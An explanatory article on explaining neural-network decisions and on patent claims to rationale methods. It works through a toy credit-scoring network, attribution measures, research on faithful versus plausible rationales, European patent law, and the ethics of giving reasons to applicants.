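# Patent claims on giving reasons for a neural network's decisions

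## What a network computes and what a patent claims

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, usually a very large one, that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a mammogram, and returns an output, such as a score or a class. Engineers call this output a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. The prediction comes without a reason. A rationale is whatever someone then offers a person as the reason, such as marked words in a text, a ranked list of factors or a sentence. Inventors have filed many patents on ways to produce rationales. Reading them requires a little knowledge of how a network calculates its output and of the difference between what a patent describes and what it protects.

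### The network as a function

The European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.5.06 of 7 November 2022* (2022), known as T 0702/20, contains one of the clearer short accounts of that arithmetic. The board explained what a neural network is while rejecting Mitsubishi Electric's claims to a sparsely connected network.

A neural network is built from neurons, or nodes, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as a threshold, to the sum. In the classical arrangement, the first layer of neurons receives the data, each inner layer processes the results of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. Without the non-linear step, several layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

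Because every neuron is a formula, substituting each layer's formulas into those of the next gives a single function from input to output for the whole network. The structure determines the function's general form, and the weights determine which function of that form it is. A structure without specified weights therefore represents a class of functions.

Training picks one function from the class. A computer runs the network on inputs whose correct outputs are known, measures the errors with a loss function, and changes the weights to reduce the loss until the developers are satisfied. The board attributed the success of training to "brute force", meaning that with very many adjustable weights and enough data, the function can approximate a wide range of relationships.

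Mitsubishi argued that a network differs from an ordinary program because its programmer can neither predict how it will work nor see what its weights mean. The European Patent Office board accepted that a programmer may not understand the individual weights. It answered that the training data and the training procedure (which must include any random starting values) still completely determine the weights and the results, and that a large network looks unpredictable only because it is complex. A single neuron that fits a line through points on a plane is easy to understand. The owner of a large network can also inspect every number in it, but lacks a short explanation of what the numbers do together.

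### One credit score, two networks

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the later arguments easier to check. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs: *x*₁, the credit they already use, and *x*₂, their late payments. The lender scales both, and neither is ever negative. The refusal score is

*f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂),

so the score rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1 and stays there however high the sum goes. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5.

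A common non-linear step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). An engineer can use it to build the score in at least two ways.

Network A: *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

Network B: *f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Network A has one inner neuron and network B has two. The credit story is made up, but network A follows a toy example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which used it to show an output that stops responding to its inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used the single-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*).

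For an applicant with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the inner neuron in network A receives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, ReLU turns that into 0, and the score is 1 − 0 = 1. In network B, the two inner neurons give ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(2) = 2, and the score is 3 − 2 = 1. Two milder cases show the function below the cap.

| Applicant (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Network A | Network B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | loan |
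| (0.4, 0.3) | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | refusal |
| (2, 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | refusal |

The agreement is general. Write *s* for the sum of the inputs. When *s* is between 0 and 1, network A gives 1 − (1 − *s*) = *s* and network B gives *s* − 0 = *s*. When *s* is above 1, network A gives 1 − 0 and network B gives *s* − (*s* − 1), which is again 1. (A negative sum would separate them: at *s* = −1 network A gives −1 and network B gives 0. The lender's scaling rules that out.)

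Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. They point out that when a structure has more weights than the function needs, training can produce either of two such networks by accident, for example because of the starting values. That applies here, because a structure with two inner neurons can implement network B, or network A if the second neuron's output has a weight of zero. An applicant could not tell from the scores which network the lender was using.

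### One prediction or the whole model

A request to "explain the network" can be about the whole model or about a single decision. The whole credit model can be explained in one line, since it just adds the inputs and caps the sum at 1. The applicant at (2, 1) is more likely to ask why their own application was refused.

Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of the whole model global. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) treats the difference as relative, so one explanation is local compared with another when it covers a subset of what the other explains. At the extreme, that subset is a single prediction. The paper's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of a number. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace |*x*| with *x*, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. The credit score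 can be simplified in the same way, by dropping the cap for applicants whose sum is 1 or less.

A one-line global account is rarely available for a real network. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a classifier of breast density that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained on 41,479 mammograms. It has 18 layers, and in testing it agreed with expert assessment 77 per cent of the time across four categories of tissue. A complete explanation of one of its classifications would list the weights, the connections and the numbers that make up the image, and derive the output from them. Erasmus and colleagues insist that this list is still an explanation, even if it is too complex for us to understand. Philosophers who think an explanation has to suit its audience would not call it one. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", and a patient gains little from either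 answer. Somebody still has to turn the complete account into one that a person can understand.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

A short rationale leaves out information, and it can sound right while being wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish two standards. A rationale is faithful if it reports what determined the network's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

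It is easy to have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a sentence to accompany each prediction. Suppose the lender adds such a component and trains it on letters from its loan officers. The sentence for the applicant at (2, 1) might well give a short employment history as the reason for the refusal. Loan officers do give that reason, and the applicant may believe it. But employment is not one of the network's two inputs, so the sentence is false about this refusal.

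The harm depends on how people use the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a rationale for it, and believes the rationale is the network's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case, because legal consequences follow from it.

People also cannot tell by looking whether a rationale is faithful to the network's workings. Anyone who could see that it was would already understand the network and not need the rationale. A more practical test is whether users make better decisions with rationales than without, which is useful to know but does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject this test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking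 highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the network reached its output.

People explain things for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of the person explaining rather than a quality of the explanation, and concludes that designing AI explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue. That seems right for a rationale built only to persuade, but less obviously so for a faithful one that a designer rewords so that applicants can follow it.

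The meaning of "faithful" is less settled than the definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research rests on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that gives different rationales for networks A and B must be unfaithful. Someone could object that the networks reason differently, since network B computes a 3 and subtracts a 2 while network A does neither. The answer depends on whether "what determined the output" means the function or the steps that carry it out. Jacovi and Goldberg do not decide this. They argue that a rationale, being an approximation, will always fail for some input, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, instead of looking for one counterexample.

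### What a patent protects

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention in the country or region where the patent is in force, generally for 20 years from the filing date. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, presents this as an exchange in which the inventor fully discloses the invention and receives the right.

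According to WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, an international application contains a request, a description, one or more claims, drawings where the invention requires them, and an abstract. The description explains the background, the problem and how the invention works. The claims are numbered sentences that define what others may not do without permission.

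An inventor might spend thirty pages describing how to tell refused applicants why the lender refused them, then claim a computer method with four steps: receive an applicant's credit use and late payments, compute a refusal score with a neural network, assign each input a share of the score, and display the input with the larger share. A competitor needs permission to carry out all four steps but, on an ordinary reading, is free to send applicants a written sentence without ever computing shares, even if the inventor recommends such sentences in the thirty pages. The claim as worded covers the method whether or not the shares are faithful.

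In Europe the rule is statutory. Under Article 69 of the European Patent Convention (European Patent Office, *Chapter III*), the claims determine the extent of protection, and the description and drawings are used to interpret them. The *Protocol on the Interpretation of Article 69 EPC* (European Patent Office) adds that protection is not confined to the strict literal meaning of the claims.

Until recently, the European Patent Office's boards disagreed about when to consult the description while judging whether an invention deserved a patent. Some did so only if a claim was unclear. *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 18 June 2025* (2025), or G 1/24, ended that practice. The case concerned a vaping product with a "gathered sheet" of tobacco material. The owner argued that the claim was new under the usual meaning of the phrase, while the opponent drew from the description a broader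 meaning under which it was not. The Enlarged Board held that the claims are the starting point and that examiners must always consult the description to interpret them. It reasoned in part that deciding a claim is clear already involves interpreting it. Examiners must therefore read a word like "explanation" in a claim together with what the description says about it.

Interpretation has limits, though. WIPO's patent drafting manual gives the example of an inventor who devises a rocking chair but claims only a seat and four legs. An older, ordinary chair defeats that claim, which leaves out the rockers. The inventor may be able to rescue the claim by adding them, if the original application disclosed them.

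The example also shows why an application is weak evidence of what anyone owns. An application is a request, and many offices publish it 18 months after filing, often before an examiner has decided anything. In many countries an examiner then compares the claims with the prior art, broadly everything already available to the public, and the applicant may have to narrow them. According to the manual, the examiner of one United States patent on a miniature cooling device reviewed nearly 15 earlier documents and used two of them to reject the claims as first filed, before granting 19 claims. Under Article 69, the published claims set the extent of protection only provisionally, and the granted claims replace them retroactively, as long as this does not widen the protection. A competitor can still get a granted patent invalidated by challenging it successfully in court or at the patent office.

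A patent claim must cover subject matter that the law allows. Many countries do not allow patents on mathematical methods, which poses a difficulty for inventions that consist largely of a mathematical function. Almost every claim must also meet three further requirements.

*Novelty* requires that the public did not have access to the claimed invention before the filing date. A claim fails if a single earlier document, such as a journal article or an older patent, contains all of its features.

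The invention must also involve an *inventive step*, which American lawyers call non-obviousness. This means that it must not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, given what was already known. When judging inventive step, unlike novelty, an examiner may combine several earlier documents.

To meet the requirement of sufficient disclosure, a patent application must explain the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. According to the European Patent Office's *Sufficiency of disclosure*, one detailed example is enough only if it lets that person carry out the invention across the whole range claimed.

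## Why it is hard to say why a network gave one prediction rather than another

Anyone who holds a copy of a trained network can recompute its output exactly from the weights. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes such a system as a "mathematical glass box". For the refused applicant at (2, 1), this calculation confirms that the score is 1. But it doesn't show what the applicant wants to know, which is whether the credit or the late payments caused the refusal, or whether paying off the credit would help.

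### Where the difficulty comes from

The obvious reason is the network's size. Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. A long list of rules isn't fathomable, but he calls it intelligible because a person can still inspect it rule by rule. A neural network is neither fathomable nor intelligible. He mentions one that sorts prisoners by their risk of reoffending, with 80 inputs and three inner layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, even this very small network has 800 + 400 + 160 = 1,360 weights, not counting those leading to the output.

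A linear model with thousands of inputs is still intelligible, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, so anyone can look up what a given input contributed. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on the others. One unit of late payments adds 1 to the credit score of an applicant with no credit in use, but adds 0 if the applicant has *x*₁ = 2. With 80 inputs, the effect of a late payment may depend on the other 79. The psychologist David Marr wrote in 1977 of phenomena that depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and Zerilli counts neural networks among them.

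A network also rarely has a separate neuron for a feature that matters to people. It stores what it learns in training as patterns across many weights. Even in tiny network B, credit use feeds into both inner neurons, and neither neuron's output means much until the last step subtracts one from the other.

The loss function used in training measures errors in a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if one uses the rule its developers intended and the other uses a shortcut. As a result, there may be no good reason behind a given prediction.

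### Dog rather than what?

Why-questions are usually contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another, but people often leave the alternative unstated. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "dog" may mean "rather than truck" or "rather than cat". *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) lists contrastive explanations among the types that researchers have applied in law, where the losing party wants to know why the decision didn't go the other way.

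Suppose a simple classifier adds up points for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

| Feature | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ear shape | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting the truck column from the dog column explains "dog rather than truck". Fur accounts for 3 points of the difference and ear shape for 1, so fur is the main reason. For "dog rather than cat", fur accounts for 3 − 3 = 0 and ear shape for 1 − (−1) = 2, so ear shape is the only reason. A rationale that highlights the fur because it contributed most to the dog score would explain the first comparison well but would not explain the second.

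The subtraction works because the points are added together. A network whose inputs interact has no such list, so someone has to decide how to produce one. The credit network also has only one output, so the contrast has to come from another input. The question is then why this applicant got this score rather than the score of a second applicant, who serves as the baseline.

### Four ways to divide up a refusal

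The baseline is an applicant at (0, 0), who has no credit in use, no late payments and a score of 0. The applicant at (2, 1) scores 1. Several measures assign each input a number, called its attribution, and four common ones give three different results here.

The *gradient* gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1) the inputs sum to 3, far above the cap, so a slight change in either leaves the score at 1, and the gradient is (0, 0).

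*Removal* sets one input to its baseline value and records how far the score falls. Removing the credit use lowers the score by *f*(2, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. Removing the late payments lowers it by *f*(2, 1) − *f*(2, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0. The result is again (0, 0).

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a neural network, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched from its baseline value to its actual value. The inputs are switched one at a time, and the average is taken over every possible order.

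- Credit use first: the score goes from *f*(0, 0) = 0 to *f*(2, 0) = 1, then stays at 1 when the late payments arrive. Credit use gets 1 and late payments get 0.
- Late payments first: the score goes from 0 to *f*(0, 1) = 1, then stays at 1. Late payments get 1 and credit use gets 0.

The averages are (1/2, 1/2).

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in the 2017 paper behind the capped example, moves all the inputs from the baseline *b* to the actual input *x* together, along a straight line, and accumulates the gradient on the way. The attribution of input *j* is

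(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα.

Here the line runs through the points (2α, α), where the inputs sum to 3α. The score rises until this sum reaches 1, at α = 1/3, and is flat after that. The gradient is therefore (1, 1) for the first third of the line and (0, 0) for the rest, so the integral is 1/3 for each input. Credit use gets 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and late payments get 1 × 1/3 = 1/3.

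The milder refusal at (0.4, 0.3) is useful for comparison, because that applicant is below the cap.

| Measure | (0.4, 0.3) | (2, 1) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | How fast does the score change if this input changes slightly? |
| Removal | (0.4, 0.3) | (0, 0) | How much lower would the score be with this input alone at its baseline? |
| Shapley values | (0.4, 0.3) | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does this input add, on average, when the inputs arrive one by one? |
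| Integrated gradients | (0.4, 0.3) | (2/3, 1/3) | How much does this input add when all the inputs grow together in proportion? |

Below the cap, the function is linear along the path from the baseline, so the last three measures agree. The gradient is a rate, so multiplying it by the inputs gives the same numbers. The three measures differ at (2, 1) because either input is enough by itself to cause the refusal.

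All four results are correct, but a lender who had to name the main factor would name credit use under one measure, report a tie under another, and have nothing to report under the other two. Paying off the credit wouldn't help the applicant, because *f*(0, 1) is still 1, but the applicant might take "credit use: 2/3" to mean that it would.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are attractive for reports to customers because their attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, here 1 − 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness. It also makes the attributions depend on the baseline. If the lender compares the applicant with someone at (1, 0), who also scores 1, there is no difference to divide and both methods give (0, 0).

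All four measures depend only on the function, so they are the same for networks A and B. But methods that pass the output back neuron by neuron, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, can give the two networks different attributions.

### Experiments where the right reason is known

With real data it is hard to tell whether a network has the right reasons, since often nobody can state the true rule. Steging and colleagues got around this by generating legal cases from a rule. They repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon on a fictional benefit that pays pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

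1. The applicant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. They paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. Their capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

Twelve inputs carry this information, and the researchers added 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the generated applicants were eligible. Ineligible applicants could fail several conditions in the first kind of data set, but failed exactly one in the second. Steging and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three inner layers and repeated the process 50 times. They then tested the networks on sets in which every applicant met all the conditions but one, so that either age or distance alone decided the case.

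The mean accuracies for the networks with one inner layer, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training data | Test: several failures possible | Test: one failure | Only age decides | Only distance decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several failures, 2,400 cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Several failures, 50,000 cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| One failure, 2,400 cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
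| One failure, 50,000 cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The networks in the first row were right about 99 per cent of the time on cases like those they had trained on, but no better than chance when the distance condition decided the outcome. This is because, in the original data of this kind, ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average, and four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of the cases correctly. A network could therefore ignore the other two with almost no increase in its loss. Bench-Capon's networks, trained on such data, approved every applicant in his distance test.

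More data of the same kind helped only a little, but data in which a single condition decided each refusal helped a great deal. Networks trained on a simplified version of the benefit, with only the age and distance conditions, learned both almost perfectly. The networks could therefore represent the conditions, but training on the original examples did little to make them do so.

The researchers found something similar with Dutch tort law, which they encoded as ten yes-or-no inputs, or 1,024 possible cases. Trained on only 500 examples, covering about 35 per cent of those cases, the networks scored 98 to 99 per cent on the ordinary test. But they did badly on acts that cannot be imputed to the person who did them and so create no duty to pay. Steging and colleagues report that the networks with three inner layers wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5 per cent of these cases, but the error rate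 calculated from their accuracy table is about 68 per cent.

These findings all come from small networks and invented cases, and the special tests require a rule that someone can write down. But if a benefits office used a network that ignored distance, a refusal letter citing the distance rule would be plausible but unfaithful to how the network reached its decision.

Attribution tools, which identify the inputs that affected a decision, may not reveal faults in a network's reasoning. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) applied two popular tools, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. The tools showed which inputs affected the decisions, but a network can use all the relevant inputs and still combine them wrongly. The paper concluded that the tools cannot fully expose an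 unsound rationale.

### The cost of finding a short reason

People generally want a short rationale, so it seems reasonable to ask for the smallest set of inputs that settles the prediction. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) turns this idea into a definition. Some inputs keep their actual values, and the rest are filled in at random. If the network's score barely changes on average, the fixed inputs are the relevant ones. The name comes from data compression. The rate is the number of inputs kept, and the distortion is the expected squared change in the score.

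For the applicant at (2, 1), credit use alone is such a set, because the score is 1 when *x*₁ = 2, whatever the late payments are. Late payments alone are another, because *x*₂ = 1 is also enough to reach the cap. This applicant therefore has two shortest reasons, and either could go into a letter.

Two inputs are easy to check by hand. The paper's proof concerns what happens as the number of inputs grows, in the special case where each input is yes or no, the filling is evenly random, and a Boolean circuit can compute the function. (ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such circuits.) A set of inputs counts as relevant if the class stays the same in at least a chosen share of the random fillings of the other inputs. The task is to decide whether a relevant set of at most *k* inputs exists.

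Many hard problems belong to a class called NP, in which finding a solution may take very long but checking one is quick. Here even the check is slow, because it involves counting how many ways of filling in the other inputs leave the network's prediction unchanged. With 30 inputs, there are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten, and for each choice there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to fill in the other twenty. The paper shows that the task is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines the difficulties of searching and counting. Computer scientists assume it is much harder than NP.

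Even approximating the smallest relevant set is hard, though an approximation would be enough for most purposes. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a significantly better result than keeping all the inputs, which is always valid but useless. The proof builds a circuit from a logical formula. The circuit has a small relevant set if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and only very large ones otherwise. A fast algorithm that reliably came close to the smallest set could therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, a standard problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

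These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network and every input, but they don't show whether the networks that lenders and hospitals train are usually easier to explain. The paper uses them to justify heuristics and proposes one that gives each part of the input a degree of relevance instead of a yes or no. It compares this method with SHAP, LIME and others by starting from random images, restoring the original pixels in each method's order of relevance, and measuring how quickly the network's score returns to its original value. The score returned fastest with the paper's method on handwritten digits, and on colour photographs it did so when only a few pixels had been restored. The test somewhat favours this method, because the method minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

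### What attributions can't tell the applicant

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can work out how the network behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. An applicant needs this information to tell whether raising or lowering an input would help, and a doctor needs it to tell whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray.

The main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

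For example, a lender might use a model with one input, *x*, where a lower score is better for the applicant. The baseline is *x* = 0 and the applicant is at *x* = 2. Two possible models both give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the applicant's value. As *x* goes from 1.5 to 2.5, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first model and falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the second. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1.5, each model's score changes in a straight line. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 in both cases, but an applicant who sees this number and reduces *x* a little will do better under the first model and worse under the second.

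The general proof constructs such a model for any local behaviour and any attribution. It gives the model the chosen behaviour near the applicant, then adjusts the model further away so that the total matches the chosen attribution. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the applicant but have different attributions because they differ near the baseline.

The theorem states the consequence in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with this input" and "the score falls". Specificity is the test's guaranteed rate of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity its guaranteed rate of correctly rejecting it, each taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. For any test that uses only the attributions,

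specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the applicant is asking about. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave as required near the applicant's value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. A family of purely linear models doesn't, and for those models the usual methods do recover the model's behaviour.

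Bilodeau and colleagues show that attribution methods can also mislead on models that weren't designed to fool anybody. For a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that at *x* = 1, and for a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also tested ten trained networks on each of eight standard data sets, one of them about credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every task, both at telling which way to move an input and at telling whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

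It makes sense that the gradient does better, since it depends only on how the network behaves near the applicant's inputs and not on the baseline. For small enough changes, it can provably be used to tell whether an input matters. It fails for larger changes. At (2, 1), for example, the gradient is zero, although reducing both inputs enough would get the applicant the loan.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the network many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 per cent of the cases in which a 5 per cent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined together. Their advice seems right for the rest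 of the subject too. The theorem doesn't make an attribution false as a division of the score, but the applicant has often asked for something else.

### Are networks explainable after all?

Erasmus and colleagues think much of the talk about unexplainable networks is confused. They argue that four of the best-known accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science apply to networks as they do to anything else. One can deduce an output from laws and facts, with the weights and structure serving as the laws. One can show that a result was probable, for instance by citing the training procedure and data to explain why a classifier is usually right. One can trace the causal processes by which signals pass between neurons, or describe the network as a mechanism made of parts and their activities.

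None of these accounts limits the length of an explanation. Replacing one law in a deduction with fifty that jointly entail it leaves the conclusion intact, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation, but never makes a thing less explainable. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that somebody can understand better. So the familiar trade-off between accuracy and explainability, if it exists, is between accuracy and understanding.

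Irrelevant premises don't disqualify an explanation either, although they may make it much worse. A full derivation of the dog score includes the fur, which is irrelevant to someone who asks "why not cat?", but they hold that the derivation still explains the score. They are probably right that nothing about networks makes them impossible to explain. But the hardness and impossibility results are about what they call interpretation, and distinguishing that from explanation doesn't remove the difficulty.

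Zerilli argues that people who need to judge whether a decision about them was justified often don't need to know a network's inner workings. When a council limits the height of new buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that decided the vote, not what happened in the councillors' brains. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. On Zerilli's view, a short account of what a network in effect "believes" will often be enough, provided that it also predicts the network's outputs well above chance. His example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Once people know about the snow, they can dismiss it as a reason without examining the network's weights.

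Some people need more than a short explanation of a network's decision, including engineers repairing a fault and anyone whose short explanation fails to predict the outputs. Sometimes the reason for a prediction is clear, but it is hard to tell whether it is a good reason. For example, a model might link asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which looks absurd until a doctor explains that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. When an odd correlation has no known explanation, even a detailed account of the system may not settle whether to trust it.

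Zerilli's standard is looser than faithfulness. He would accept a rationale that cites race when the model used age and criminal record, considering it somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. The benefit experiments show the risk of this standard. The explanation "the network applies the six legal conditions" would have predicted about 99 per cent of the outputs on ordinary cases, far better than chance, but only about half in cases where distance decided the outcome. Zerilli could correctly answer that the explanation fails his own test in those cases, but someone would have to think of testing them to find that out.

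## Why reasons matter to the people a network judges

People ask for reasons for different purposes, and a rationale that serves one purpose can be useless for another. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability*, distinguish people by their relation to the system. A mortgage applicant or a prisoner receives a prediction without using the system. A doctor uses the system and is responsible for what happens next, but the prediction is about the patient. Regulators, accident investigators and courts examine the system from outside, sometimes years later. The ethical arguments for giving reasons start from these different positions and call for different rationales.

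### Contesting a mistake

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, later gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

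To contest a mistake, a person needs to know which of their data the lender used and whether those data affected the outcome. The explanation must reflect how the network actually reached its decision, because a plausible but false one leads the person to correct the wrong record.

A person needs more than an attribution. Suppose the applicant at (2, 1) discovers that the late payments, to which integrated gradients attributed a third of the score, belong to someone else with the same name. Correcting the record gives *f*(2, 0) = 1, so the lender refuses again. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.3), the same correction lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4, and the lender approves the loan. Someone has to run the network on the corrected data to find out which mistakes affect the decision.

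Often only the applicant knows that the payments in the lender's records aren't theirs. A sceptic could say that auditors should check those records instead, but audits are good at finding errors that recur and could miss a mistake in one person's file. The need to catch such mistakes seems the most secure argument for telling individuals something about the decision.

### Knowing what to change

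An applicant who accepts the refusal may still want a loan next year. That applicant needs a counterfactual, which is an altered input, usually close to the original, for which the network would have given a different prediction. The applicant at (0.4, 0.3) has two simple counterfactuals. Reducing credit use to 0.2 or late payments to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.5, which the lender accepts. The applicant at (2, 1) has to change both inputs because each is above 0.5 by itself.

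Attributions are a poor guide to what a person should change. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that the shares assigned to the inputs can be the same whether a small reduction in an input would help or hurt the person.

A true counterfactual can still be poor advice. Nobody can undo a late payment, and it may take years to drop off the record. By then the lender may have retrained the network. People may also learn to game the system, for example by closing an account that counts against them even though closing it makes them no more likely to repay. The lender can reduce that risk by choosing the network's inputs more carefully. It can also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, since a counterfactual that correctly describes the past decision may not otherwise help with the next one.

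### Detecting discrimination

A single rationale is weak evidence of discrimination. If the network has no input for sex, the methods described so far will never attribute anything to sex, even if the network has in effect inferred it from the applicant's job and purchases. Discrimination usually shows up when comparing applicants who are otherwise alike, or the refusal rates of whole groups. An applicant who has only their own letter can make neither comparison. The argument therefore supports giving regulators and consumer organisations information about the whole model at least as strongly as it supports writing to applicants.

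Individual rationales can still prompt an inquiry. A letter that gives the applicant's postcode as a reason may lead a lawyer to ask who lives there. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that people need explanations to recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain. It hopes that explanations will also reveal biased data or a failure to validate the system, but a list of the inputs that affected one prediction does not show how anyone collected the data or tested the model.

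### Reasons owed to a person

Some people think a lender owes an applicant a justification for its decision, even if the decision is correct and nothing could change it, because the applicant is a person whose life the decision affects.

McDermid and colleagues point out that current explanation methods don't supply a justification. The methods describe which features a model weighted heavily, and those features got their weights because they produced accurate results in training. To say why it was right to use them, someone has to go back to the choices people made when they built the system. For example, "Your late payments added 0.3 to your score" only describes how a lender's model reached its result. Only the lender can justify using late payments, by saying something like "We count late payments from the last three years because people who have them default more often, and we think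 that is fair."

Reasons also matter for blame. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, observe that we normally need to know what motivated someone before we can decide whether to resent what they did. They think we can't learn this from current explanations of automated decisions. Even if a network has no motives to resent, the lender does, and it chose the inputs, the training data and the cut-off. The lender also needs a faithful account of the network, since it can't honestly defend its reasons for a refusal without knowing what determined the score.

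### Staying responsible for a decision

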